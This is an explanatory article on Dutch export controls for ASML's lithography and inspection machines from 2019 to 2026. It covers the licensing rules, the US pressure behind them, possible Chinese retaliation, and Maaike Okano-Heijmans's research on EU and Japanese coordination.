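# Maaike Okano-Heijmans on chip export controls, ASML and the Dutch position

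## Okano-Heijmans, ASML and the Dutch export controls

Maaike Okano-Heijmans is a senior research fellow at the Clingendael Institute, an international affairs think tank in The Hague, where she leads the programme on the geopolitics of technology and digitalisation. According to her Clingendael profile, which now lists her as *Maaike Heijmans*, she has taught at Leiden University since 2012 and holds a doctorate on economic diplomacy with a special focus on Japan. Her subjects include export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge can leave a country. The Netherlands has applied such controls to a growing range of chipmaking machines since 2023. They mainly affect sales to China by ASML, a company in Veldhoven that makes the machines for printing circuits on silicon.

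Okano-Heijmans has addressed the subject in a handful of pieces, several with co-authors. A chapter on Japan came out in February 2023, and a press interview followed in March, the month the Dutch government announced its export control plans. Of these pieces, *Balancing openness, economic security and national security*, an April 2024 report written with Gomes and Dekker, deals most directly with export controls. It is mainly about quantum technology, treats the chip controls as the precedent, and draws on interviews and two scenario workshops with experts. An article on China policy appeared in June 2024, and papers on Europe's technology dependence and on AI chips followed in 2025.

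### What the machines do

A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and projects the pattern onto a silicon wafer. In the newest machines, the light bounces off the mask instead. The factory repeats this step for many layers, and between exposures other machines deposit material, remove it and clean the wafer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ranks five kinds of lithography in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. Extreme ultraviolet, or EUV, ranks highest. Chipmakers use it for chips at what the industry calls 5 nanometres (nm) and below, as Flaherty notes in *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment*. Three kinds of deep ultraviolet, or DUV, rank next, the best of which is "immersion". An older kind, already in wide use by the mid-1980s,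 ranks last.

Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, and EUV light has a far shorter wavelength than the 193 nm of an immersion machine. Immersion gets more out of the longer wavelength by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The Dutch rules contain the formula for the smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

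The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and in air it cannot exceed 1. A "dry" machine at 193 nm therefore cannot resolve features smaller than about 48 nm. Reaching the Dutch cut-off of 45 nm takes an aperture of about 1.07, which at that wavelength is possible only with immersion. The cut-off therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones, although its wording does not mention water.

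The second measurement in the rules is overlay, which is how accurately a machine places a new pattern on one it has already printed. A factory can get finer detail than one exposure allows by exposing a single layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. The best immersion machines can make fairly advanced chips this way if each exposure is accurately aligned. Overlay is a real distance, unlike the "7 nm" or "14 nm" in the name of a chip generation, and a lower figure means a better machine. Two overlay limits, 1.50 nm and 2.40 nm, account for most of the changes to ASML's product list since 2023.

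ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. It has Japanese competitors in lithography more broadly, but CSIS put the combined share of Dutch and Japanese firms in the two main types of machine, steppers and scanners, at more than 99 percent in 2019. China's leading producer, SMEE, was then marketing only dry systems, and CSIS judged its DUV scanners to be more than 15 years behind the Dutch and Japanese ones. Lithography is a choke point because its few suppliers can block everyone further down the production chain. ASML reported net sales of €32.7 billion and 535 systems sold in its *2025 Annual Report*.

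### How a licence works

The EU Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Its Annex I lists the items that need a licence to leave the Union, and each member state grants or refuses licences for its own exporters. Article 9 lets a government require licences for other items for reasons of public security or human rights, and Article 10 lets other member states apply the same requirement.

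The Netherlands used that opening in 2023, when it published the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. An exporter applies to Dutch Customs for a licence and supplies the machine's final destination and the names and addresses of the recipient and end user. Customs may also ask for the sales contract and a statement about the end use. The trade minister can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, mostly to ensure that the machine reaches the stated buyer and is used for the stated purpose. Officials weigh the machine's properties, the user and the country case by case against three strategic aims, the first of which is to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military use.

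The minister may withdraw a licence already granted if the application contained false information, if the exporter breaks the conditions, or if foreign and security policy gives reason to. In the first months, the government partly revoked a licence for shipments of two ASML immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML announced this on 1 January 2024 in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) and said it affected a small number of customers in China.

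The ministry expected only 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. It estimated the administrative cost to companies at no more than €334,000 initially and €54,000 a year. These figures exclude any losses from refused licences.

### From EUV to the older machines, 2019 to 2025

The Dutch government imposed the first restriction without a new control list. According to CSIS, it stopped granting licences for EUV scanners to China in 2019. Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* attributes the policy to American pressure and adds that the government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. ASML continued to sell DUV machines to China.

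On 7 October 2022 the United States went much further, with rules meant to stop Chinese companies from making logic chips at the 16 nm generation or better, or comparable memory chips. The US Department of Commerce listed eleven types of equipment that only advanced factories need, and set a presumption of denial for licences to supply them to Chinese-owned companies. For equipment used to make both older and newer chips, the restrictions depended on the factory. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, then the most advanced Chinese maker of logic chips. SMIC's 14 nm plants faced a presumption of denial for both kinds of equipment, while its 28 nm plants could still buy the general-purpose kind.

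Washington imposed the controls alone, after consulting its allies. This left a gap, because American firms dominate several kinds of chipmaking equipment but not lithography. Dutch and Japanese companies could also have moved into the business that American firms had to give up. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

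In late January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an arrangement. They published no text, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word for it than "deal". People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and keep their companies from replacing American suppliers. CSIS inferred that the restrictions would cover immersion DUV machines but not dry ones, based on the American thresholds and earlier US advice, including a 2021 recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to deny China both EUV and immersion machines.

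The Dutch half became public on 8 March 2023, when Liesje Schreinemacher, then trade minister, told parliament in a letter (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023) that the government would control the most advanced immersion DUV machines and certain deposition equipment. She would have preferred a joint decision in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods. Russia is a member and could block the proposal, so the Netherlands would submit it there and draw up a national list in the meantime. Neither the letter nor the regulation that followed contains the word "China", and the government has consistently called the measure country-neutral. The letter does cite talks with "international partners" as one reason for the new controls.

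"Most advanced" had not yet been defined, but ASML interpreted it the same day, in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), as the NXT:2000i and later immersion systems. The government published the regulation on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September 2023, according to the official English announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The regulation covers immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, some deposition equipment, the protective films for EUV masks, and related software and technical knowledge, but it does not name any models. ASML confirmed its earlier interpretation in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), which said that every shipment of an NXT:2000i or later immersion system would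 need a Dutch licence and that, apart from EUV, no other ASML system would.

That left the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, older immersion machines with a somewhat larger overlay. Within seven weeks of the Dutch rules taking effect, the United States claimed authority over some sales of these machines. American export law covers a product made abroad if it contains more than a minimum share of American content. In October 2023, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lowered that share to zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, so any American content would be enough. The zero threshold applied from 17 November 2023, and only to machines bound for the development or production of advanced chips. After talks with the US government, ASML said the rule affected "a limited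 number of advanced production facilities".

The American band began at 1.50 nm, exactly where the Dutch list stopped. The bureau also included an exception that would lift the zero threshold for machines from any country that put them on its own control list. The Netherlands could therefore regain the decision over exports if it controlled the machines itself.

On 6 September 2024 Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor, announced that exports of immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm would need a Dutch licence from the next day. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) quotes her as saying she made the decision "for reasons of security", because technical progress had made these exports riskier. The explanatory note in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister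 voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) gives the same reason and does not mention the American rule. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) cites the exception in that rule by section number and says the company will now apply to the Dutch government, instead of the US government, for licences to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML called this "a technical change" and did not change its financial forecasts.

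Both accounts can be true, but the timing and the matching figures suggest that the American exception was part of the reason. The change also widened the licensing requirement as it moved from the US to the Netherlands. The US threshold depended on what the buyer meant to make, whereas the Dutch requirement covers every export of these machines outside the EU. Even a Chinese factory that makes only older chips must now wait for a Dutch licensing decision before it can receive an NXT:1980i. The effect depends on how readily the Dutch government grants such licences. The ministry expected nine applications at first and five a year afterwards.

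The next extension went beyond lithography machines, mainly adding measuring and inspection equipment. This included optical and electron-beam systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on a patterned wafer, and ASML makes both types. Klever announced the extension on 15 January 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' news page *Export controls on strategic goods and services*, and it took effect on 1 April. Van Gerven (2025) links it to an American update of 2 December 2024 in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*. Van Gerven also cites ASML's figure that leading-edge factories deal with defects below 10 nm, so the limit also covers equipment well below the leading edge.

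The trade ministry described the additions as a "very limited" number of technologies, Reuters reported in *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*, and ASML again expected no further effect on its business. The list in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) is longer than the headlines suggested. It also includes more deposition equipment, two kinds of cleaning equipment, and software for designing the patterns on DUV masks. One entry covers equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by as little as 1 percent, which extended the controls beyond new sales to upgrades for machines that customers already own.

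From 15 November 2025, the EU's common export control list included immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, including the NXT:2000i and its successors. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) therefore removed them from the Dutch national list. The group that includes the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i stayed on the national list, along with the inspection equipment. The procedure hardly changed for ASML, because Dutch Customs converted the existing licences itself and the Dutch government still decides on new ones for both groups.

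## What the Netherlands has to weigh

The Dutch government decides on each licence, so it needs a view of what the controls are for. In a March 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, Schreinemacher listed three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable end uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction; to prevent undesirable long-term strategic dependence; and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. She treated all three as matters of national and international security.

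In their April 2024 report, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues identify technological leadership as the new element in export controls. States built the existing control regimes to stop the spread of weapons, a goal a government can pursue without caring who earns money from a machine. Technological leadership, however, is also a commercial position. Governments, starting with the American one, began using export controls for economic purposes as well as security, keeping rivals away from the newest chip technology while building up their own industries. The Dutch government put this change in writing, while most others made it tacitly.

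The report dates the written version to March 2023, but Schreinemacher had already sent the Tweede Kamer nearly the same list on 1 December 2022. In that letter she said that the cabinet had adopted the framework on 18 December 2020. That was almost two years before the American rules of October 2022, so the Dutch interest in leadership did not begin as a reaction to them, although Washington had been pressing The Hague over EUV machines since the first Trump administration. In a May 2025 letter to parliament, the Dutch government (2025) was explicit about the economic side, writing that leadership in chips matters for strategic autonomy, military advantage and the country's earning power.

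The leadership aim can also be a reason both to refuse and to grant a licence. Suppose a Chinese maker of car chips wants an older immersion machine, and the military risk is small. Refusing the licence might slow a future competitor, but granting it brings ASML money to develop its next machine. The government acknowledged the second effect in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer during the 2022–2023 session, saying that open global value chains help to finance future innovation and therefore Dutch leadership.

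Okano-Heijmans and colleagues propose that the multilateral regimes start discussing controls based on economic security, which means protecting an economy from foreign dependence, pressure and loss of technology. The regimes would keep these talks separate from those on nuclear weapons and missiles, where countries broadly agree, so that a quarrel over market positions would not damage that agreement.

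It is less clear how this would work for chip machines. The same immersion machine can make chips for phones and for missiles, and the Dutch case for controlling it rests on both security and leadership. The report calls the Wassenaar talks on dual-use controls deadlocked, and a more divisive agenda is unlikely to help. European law is another obstacle. Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation does not list industrial advantage as a ground for national controls, so a government that openly described a control as economic would weaken its legal basis.

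### A threat without a name

Outsiders have trouble judging how well the controls serve the aim of preventing military use. Frans-Paul van der Putten, an independent researcher and co-founder of the Clingendael China Centre, complained of this in *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests* (2023), soon after the government published the 2023 regulation. He pointed out that the official texts refer to military applications and "public security interests" without specifying which interests are at stake or how China threatens them.

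Van der Putten reconstructed three possible concerns. China might use better chips for cyberattacks on Dutch targets, or to strengthen the forces it uses to pressure Taiwan. The Netherlands might also be acting because the United States expects allies with a chip industry to support its restrictions. These concerns lead to different policies. If the concern is military, Dutch intelligence can help decide which machines matter, whereas a policy meant to satisfy Washington has to change whenever US policy does. Van der Putten doubted that withholding foreign technology would stop China's military development, and asked the government to explain its assumptions.

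The country-neutral wording makes such an explanation harder to give. According to Okano-Heijmans's article *Technological de-risking in Netherlands-China Relations* (Clingendael, June 2024), Dutch officials avoid "the C-word", but there can be "little doubt" that China is the main reason for the wider economic security policy.

The neutral wording fits the case-by-case test in the EU regulation and gives Beijing less to object to. According to the article, the EU's description of China as a partner, competitor and rival all at once also let the Dutch government justify the controls on security grounds while still working on the wider trade relationship. But because the wording is neutral, parliament and ASML cannot easily check whether a particular restriction addresses a particular threat.

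### The costs of controls

The April 2024 report lists several drawbacks of controls. They can slow innovation at home and cut off cooperation with foreign researchers and companies. They make recruitment harder while firms everywhere are competing for the same specialists. A country that withdraws from joint work also knows less about what its rivals are researching and how far they have come. The expectation of future controls is enough to cause some of this damage. According to the report, Western researchers and start-ups are already holding back from projects in adversary countries.

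Okano-Heijmans and colleagues make this argument chiefly about quantum technology, in research for Quantum Delta NL, an organisation that promotes the Dutch quantum sector. Their strongest point is that nobody yet knows which parts of the quantum supply chain will become choke points, so a control imposed too soon could prevent a European company from ever holding one. This barely applies to lithography, where ASML has held a choke point for years. They warn against copying chip controls onto other technologies, and for the same reason, not all the drawbacks they list apply to chips.

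The concern about losing visibility probably applies best to ASML. The company services machines inside its customers' factories, so its engineers presumably learn something about what those factories can make. A ban on servicing would cut off much of that information. The MATCH Act would impose such a ban, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The US bill was introduced in April 2026 to press allies into tighter controls on chipmaking equipment for China.

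The recruitment problem applies less to the Netherlands. Dutch rules require a licence to send controlled knowledge out of the EU, but this does not in itself prevent ASML from hiring a foreign engineer in Veldhoven. The rules are more likely to affect joint research with Chinese partners.

The report barely covers lost sales, because most quantum companies have little to sell. For ASML, lost sales are the obvious cost, but the controls have so far had little visible effect on its total revenue. In March 2023 the company expected no material effect on its forecast for that year or on its longer-term plans, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch government updates export controls*. ASML (2025) described its business in China as "very strong" in both 2024 and 2025, but expected a significant decline there in 2026.

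China is expected to account for about 20 percent of ASML's sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times citing ASML's October results. In July, ASML (2026) forecast total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion, so China's share would be roughly €9 billion. The percentage is a poor measure of the controls' effect because it also falls when customers elsewhere buy more.

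ASML's customers have been buying much more. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027, but its customers' forecasts kept rising. A manufacturer that cannot build machines fast enough loses less from a refused licence than one with idle production lines. Refused licences could therefore cost ASML more once AI demand slackens, especially if Chinese factories have found other suppliers by then.

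### Chinese retaliation

China can also retaliate against the Netherlands in ways that do not appear in ASML's accounts. A few days after the March 2023 announcement, the Dutch news agency ANP asked Okano-Heijmans what to expect. *Joris Teer* (2023), a page of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), preserves the interview. Teer, an HCSS analyst, spoke to ANP for the same article.

Judging from China's earlier trade disputes, Okano-Heijmans thought there was a real chance that it would retaliate. How and when were very hard to predict, and it could happen "tomorrow" or in half a year. She mentioned petty harassment, such as customs officers holding up Dutch goods over "administrative problems", and China's restrictions on tourism and exports of rare metals in other disputes. But China's main quarrel was with the United States, and it needed the EU for trade and diplomacy, so a very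 harsh response against the Netherlands was less likely, particularly if the rest of the EU supported the Dutch.

Teer noted that the Netherlands had so far escaped large-scale retaliation, even though it had withheld the EUV licence since 2019 and its parliament had passed a motion calling China's treatment of people in Xinjiang genocide. One possible reason was that the Dutch had a lot of technology to offer. Teer also listed the raw materials that gave China leverage over chipmakers, including gallium, rare earths and cobalt.

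On 3 July 2023 China's commerce ministry announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics, would need a licence from 1 August. The Dutch government had published its regulation three days earlier. The interval fits Okano-Heijmans's half-year, and the precedents she gave included restrictions on metals, though Teer named gallium.

Three days is very little time to prepare a licensing system, so the publication on 30 June was probably not the trigger. But the Dutch plans had been public since March, and China had faced the American rules since the previous October. China applied its measure to all destinations and cited national security, much as the Netherlands had. Beijing was most likely responding to the US-led chip controls as a whole, including the Dutch ones, though the timing alone cannot prove this.

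On 3 December 2024, one day after Washington extended its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States, a much clearer target than its earlier measure had. The ban did not cover the Netherlands, although by then the Dutch required their own export licences for the older immersion machines. This supports Okano-Heijmans's view that China's main dispute was with Washington.

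China took its harshest measure against a Dutch interest in October 2025. The Dutch government had taken control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and within days China blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations. Carmakers in Europe soon feared running out of basic chips. The dispute shows that China's need for the EU offers less protection than the interview suggested, and that China can act within days. It does not count as the retaliation that Okano-Heijmans predicted, because the ASML controls did not cause it.

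The risk of retaliation also strengthens the government's case for avoiding dependence. Controls on chip machines invite Chinese pressure wherever the Netherlands relies on China, and raw materials are an obvious example. A government that wants to keep restricting ASML's exports therefore has a reason to spend money on other sources of those materials, even if they cost more than the Chinese ones.

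### Protecting and investing

Okano-Heijmans's June 2024 article describes a policy moving in that direction. In 2019 the Dutch government summed up its approach to China as "open where possible, protect where necessary". By 2024, in the article's wording, this had become "protect where necessary and invest in technological leadership". The new phrase leaves out openness, although the article adds that many officials still worry about giving up too much of it.

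Attitudes to Chinese ownership had already changed considerably before the 2025 dispute over Nexperia. Chinese investors acquired a majority stake in the company in 2016 without controversy. When Nexperia bought the Dutch chip company Nowi in late 2022, the purchase was one of the first deals the government considered under its new investment screening law. The government concluded in 2024 that the law did not cover the deal, but members of parliament still demanded action.

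The largest investment mentioned in the article is Project Beethoven, which provides €2.5 billion for the chip industry around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters. Such spending serves the leadership aim without taking anything away from a foreign customer, so it provokes China less than an export control does. It can also make up for some of the innovation lost to export controls. But it does not replace a refused sale, and its effect on ASML's lead will take years to appear.

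Okano-Heijmans warned that the government might undercut its own policy. The coalition agreement of May 2024 promised to reduce strategic dependence but also proposed structural cuts to research, innovation and the civil service. She thought these cuts could weaken both the companies that are supposed to stay ahead and the officials who design and apply the controls. This matters for licensing because case-by-case decisions depend on people who understand the machines.

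### What companies make of it

Much of the burden of economic security falls on businesses, but the government knew little about how they saw it, so the Ministry of Economic Affairs commissioned a survey of companies in critical technologies and vital services. In *How Dutch companies deal with economic security*, Okano-Heijmans, van der Laan and Houtkamp (2025) reported that 90 companies started the questionnaire between May and July 2025 and 67 finished it. Only 54 percent knew the term "economic security", compared with 99 percent in a survey of 100 Japanese companies. After reading the ministry's definition, 87 percent saw risks or challenges that could affect them now or in the future.

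The comparison with Japan probably makes the Dutch look worse than they are. About a fifth of the Dutch respondents had ten or fewer employees, and 70 percent of the large companies knew the term "economic security". Japan also gave the term a legal meaning when it passed an economic security law in 2022. The 87 percent figure calls for some caution too, because the question came right after a definition that mentioned risk, and few managers would rule out every future problem.

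Okano-Heijmans and colleagues say they could not determine whether the sample was representative, because no complete list of such companies exists. Business associations and Quantum Delta NL helped with the survey, and quantum firms responded in relatively large numbers. The percentages also include answers from companies that did not finish the survey. The results are preliminary, come from a small group and do not measure support for the controls on ASML.

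The survey responses show where the interests of companies and the state differ. Two-thirds of respondents took protective measures to keep their business running, while 43 percent also wanted to contribute to national security. The most common obstacle was cost, which 67 percent mentioned. The gap between worry and action was widest for supply chains, where 61 percent felt vulnerable but only 38 percent had acted. A company that adds a second supplier pays for it immediately but may never know which crisis it avoided.

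### Too much or too late

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that the US-led restrictions had become more economically motivated over time. In the 2022–2023 session, a member of the Tweede Kamer asked whether the government took into account that the proposed ban on selling DUV machines to China might have economic motives, and the government said yes. The Dutch aim of leadership is also partly economic, so ASML has little ground to object to economic motives in themselves. Its stronger complaint is that a Dutch company bears the cost of protecting an American advantage.

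The MATCH Act has sharpened that complaint. IO+ put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, which would be most of what ASML expects to sell in China in a year. Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) reported that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued against the bill in October 2026. He said it would restrict technology that is already eleven years old, while China imports many 3 and 4 nm chips. He also thought it unrealistic to stop Chinese development this way, and warned that China might illegally copy Western technology faster.

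The point about imported chips is weaker than it sounds, because a country that can buy advanced chips but cannot make them can still be cut off. The American rules of 2022 were meant to preserve that dependence. The warning about copying is plausible, but it comes from a company with billions of euros at stake, and China had strong reasons to build its own machines before anyone proposed the bill. Zhang also reports Fouquet saying that Chinese demand remains strong and that new factories should support it in 2027 and beyond. If so, Chinese suppliers cannot yet replace ASML, and the Netherlands can still withhold machines that China needs.

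The Dutch government sided with ASML on the bill. It formally rejected the MATCH Act in November 2026, citing sovereignty and the economic risks to the company, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

The Dutch politician Dilan Yesilgöz has criticised the controls from the opposite side, arguing they came too late. The dates give this some support, because for about four years after the government stopped EUV exports, ASML could sell its best immersion machines to China without a Dutch licence under the national list. Those machines stay useful for a long time. Stricter rules now would not remove them from Chinese factories, though limits on parts, upgrades and servicing could make them less productive.

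Dutch controls also have to work for parts, not only whole machines. In December 2025 Dutch media reported that an ASML part had reached a Chinese military institute, the kind of end use the government had set out to prevent. If the part needed no licence, the control list has a gap that banning more types of machine would not close. If it did need one, the weakness is in checking who the buyer is and where the goods end up. Those checks require the trained officials whose jobs the 2024 coalition proposed to cut.

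## Dealing with Washington alone, with Japan or through the EU

Because ASML dominates lithography, Dutch licensing decisions matter to both Washington and Beijing, and both have reason to press The Hague. In their April 2024 report, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues describe how the Dutch government at first discussed export controls on its own with the United States, then realised that owning a choke point had left the country exposed. It came to favour a coordinated European approach that could shield it from pressure from either side.

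A rule shared by many EU member states would protect the Netherlands by spreading responsibility. If the Netherlands alone refuses to export a machine to China, Beijing can single out Dutch exporters for retaliation, and if the Dutch alone resist an American request, Washington has only one small ally to persuade. With a shared rule, either power would have to confront a much larger economy.

Dutch officials came to this view slowly. According to the report, they were at first reluctant to give the European Commission even a coordinating role, and their change of position became clear only from the end of 2022, shortly after the American rules of that October. Okano-Heijmans held this view by August 2019, when she and Dekker published a paper on the US–China technology dispute whose title called for EU action on export control.

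### Obstacles to a European shield

Each member state is responsible for its own national security, so the Commission cannot grant or refuse ASML an export licence. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues think this is highly unlikely to change. The EU is a full member of only one of the multilateral control regimes, the Australia Group, which deals mainly with chemical weapons. Commission officials discussed controls with the Americans in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which helped coordinate sanctions on Russia within weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But the Commission officials had no mandate to steer controls and knew less about them than national officials did.

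Member states also want different things from Washington. Eastern and Nordic countries regard American military power, through NATO, as a core part of their security and often accommodate American positions. A government that relies on the United States to deter Russia has little reason to risk a quarrel over a Dutch company's sales to China. The report concludes that Europeans could better resist American pressure if they depended less on the United States, especially in defence. That is probably right, but reducing this dependence would take many years and is beyond the power of export control officials.

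The Wassenaar Arrangement offers no way around these differences, because Russia's membership has deadlocked its talks on dual-use goods. The report gives two further reasons why the control regimes have stalled. Private companies develop technology faster than the regimes can revise their lists, and the regimes handle software and knowledge badly because their founders designed them for physical goods. Neither reason explains much about lithography, because an immersion machine is a large physical object and, as Bora and Rueda (2025) note in a policy brief for the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy in Brussels, ASML released the NXT:1980i in 2015. For chip machines, the main obstacle is Russia, and a smaller group of states can avoid it by agreeing on controls among themselves.

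### Four scenarios for 2030

Okano-Heijmans and colleagues explored the options in interviews and in two workshops, held in November and December 2023 with Dutch and international experts on export controls and quantum technology. They assumed competition with China and varied how far EU states cooperate with each other and how far the United States cooperates with them.

| | The US acts unilaterally | The US cooperates |
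|---|---|---|
| **EU states act separately** | Washington presses member states one at a time. The Netherlands owns a choke point but has little negotiating power. | Washington treats member states as equals, according to the technology they hold. The Dutch build a strong relationship with the US, but industries elsewhere in the EU may suffer. |
| **EU states coordinate** | Member states respond jointly to American measures, and the Netherlands takes a leading role among them. | The EU and the US form a more equal partnership and give equal weight to the effects of controls on both their industries. |

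The events of 2023 come closest to the top left. The report is less clear about what "coordinate" means. In its main text, national governments keep the power to license, while the appendix describes a hypothetical EU-wide regime in which the EU makes the rules and speaks for its members. The first needs political will, and the second would need governments to give up the licensing power that the authors expect them to keep.

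Workshop participants rated a coordinated EU with a cooperative United States as the most desirable future, but the authors call it an "optimal but utopian vision for many". They expect Washington to go on choosing individual governments to negotiate with whenever that suits it. They also expect member states to lack the leverage to chart their own path, because those states depend on the United States for defence, and to very different degrees. They find a lighter version more plausible, with more cooperation inside the EU and more alignment with Washington than in 2024, a standard that almost any progress would meet.

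These judgements come from a small group of experts and are weak evidence of how likely each future is. Quantum Delta NL, which funded the research, represents a sector that would rather follow one set of European rules than many national ones, so its experts could be expected to favour harmonisation. But the case for a shield does not depend on their judgements, because ASML's experience supports it.

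### Technology holders first

As a remedy, the report proposes that member states with advanced capabilities in a technology first meet to work out which controls they prefer, without waiting for all 27 governments. One or more of them would then adopt a national control under Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation and notify the Commission and the other members. The Commission publishes these national lists, most recently in July 2026 according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Other governments can then copy the control under Article 10, and over time the item can move to the common EU list.

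Whether other member states copy the Dutch control matters for sales of second-hand machines. If a chip factory in another member state wanted to sell a used NXT:1980i to China, it would deal with its own government, not the Dutch one. The factory could export the machine without a licence unless that government had adopted the same control or could invoke another rule.

Copying also helps governments that lack their own specialists. The report contrasts European capacity with that of the US Commerce Department, which has a large team to design and enforce controls. Each additional country that applies a control also shares the work and any foreign backlash.

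VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023) reports that the Commission's first summary contained only the Dutch and Spanish lists, which covered equipment for making semiconductors and quantum computers, among other things. Publishing a list does not oblige other member states to follow it.

A coalition of technology holders is also hard to form in lithography, because the Netherlands is the only member state with a company like ASML. Germany comes closest, with two key ASML suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. Such a coalition suits quantum technology better, since the Netherlands, Germany and France are all investing in it and no single country controls the supply chain.

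### EU coordination by 2026

The Commission made its own case for coordination in a White Paper in January 2024, with reasoning close to the Dutch government's. Bora and Rueda quote its warning that the lack of a common voice "exposes individual Member States to geopolitical pressures", both from allies who want matching controls and from countries that threaten retaliation. The Commission proposed a high-level forum and better coordination of national lists before governments adopt them.

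When Okano-Heijmans and colleagues wrote, only the Netherlands and Sweden had officially responded. Both supported more coordination but wanted controls to remain a national power. After the disagreement over ASML's sales, the outgoing Dutch cabinet also planned to propose greater use of the Dual-Use Regulation, according to Techzine's *ASML turmoil drives Netherlands to better EU coordination on exports*.

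The clearest progress came in November 2025. The EU normally updates its common list to match what the multilateral regimes have agreed, but this time it also added items that EU member states endorsed and on which the regimes had failed to reach unanimity, according to ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The update took over the NXT:2000i and its successors from the Dutch list, so the route through a national list worked and got around the Russian veto. This route was meant to be fast, but it took more than two years from the first Dutch rule.

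Other steps have been smaller. The European Commission (2026) reported in June that it had issued recommendations on coordinating national lists and had begun evaluating the Dual-Use Regulation. A public consultation on whether the regulation was still fit for purpose ran until 15 October, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). Governments now know more about each other's controls, but each still decides on its own licences. That matches the European half of the outcome Okano-Heijmans and colleagues thought plausible.

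### The case for keeping control national

France and Germany have resisted a larger role for Brussels. Bora and Rueda report that the French and German defence ministers responded to the Commission's plans by saying that the Commission "has no role to play" in export controls. The two countries prefer separate agreements, such as the one with Spain on exports of their planned combat aircraft. The ministers may have been thinking more of weapons than of chip machines, but the principle they defended applies to both.

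More EU control could also recreate the Wassenaar problem on a smaller scale. EU foreign and security policy requires the consent of every member state. If the EU decided on export controls in the same way, a single government could block new controls.

The Netherlands also has reason to be cautious about seeking protection in a joint decision, which would depend on the votes of governments that lose nothing when ASML loses a sale. Some of them might support the American position to protect their relationship with Washington, and so put more pressure on the Netherlands.

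However, different national rules make evasion easier. The Commission found in 2011 that one member state might prohibit an export that another allowed freely. Bora and Rueda count ASML among the companies open to reform. The risk of evasion is smaller for new lithography machines, which one company makes and one government licenses, than for parts and second-hand equipment. A common list with national licensing deals with much of that risk and leaves the Dutch government in charge of ASML's sales, so it is better for the Netherlands than a European licensing authority.

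### Japan as the other technology holder

For lithography, the natural partner for the Netherlands is Japan, which is outside the EU. *Japan*, a chapter Okano-Heijmans and Gomes wrote in February 2023 for a report on Dutch semiconductor interests in Asia, describes both countries as caught in the contest between the United States and China. American officials began a campaign to limit ASML's exports to China in 2018, and after October 2022 they repeatedly asked their allies to adopt matching controls.

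Tokyo went along "reluctantly" in January 2023, and the chapter gives reasons to expect this. China was Japan's largest trading partner and still supplied about 60 percent of its rare earths in 2019, down from more than 80 percent in 2010. Japan had also conceded to Washington over chips in 1986, when it accepted a semiconductor agreement because it was afraid of losing the American market. According to the chapter, that agreement caused much of the decline of Japan's chip industry. Japan's share of the world chip market fell from over half in 1988 to less than a tenth. Japan's government can settle its position without consulting 26 others, as an EU member would, but it also lacks the protection of a bloc.

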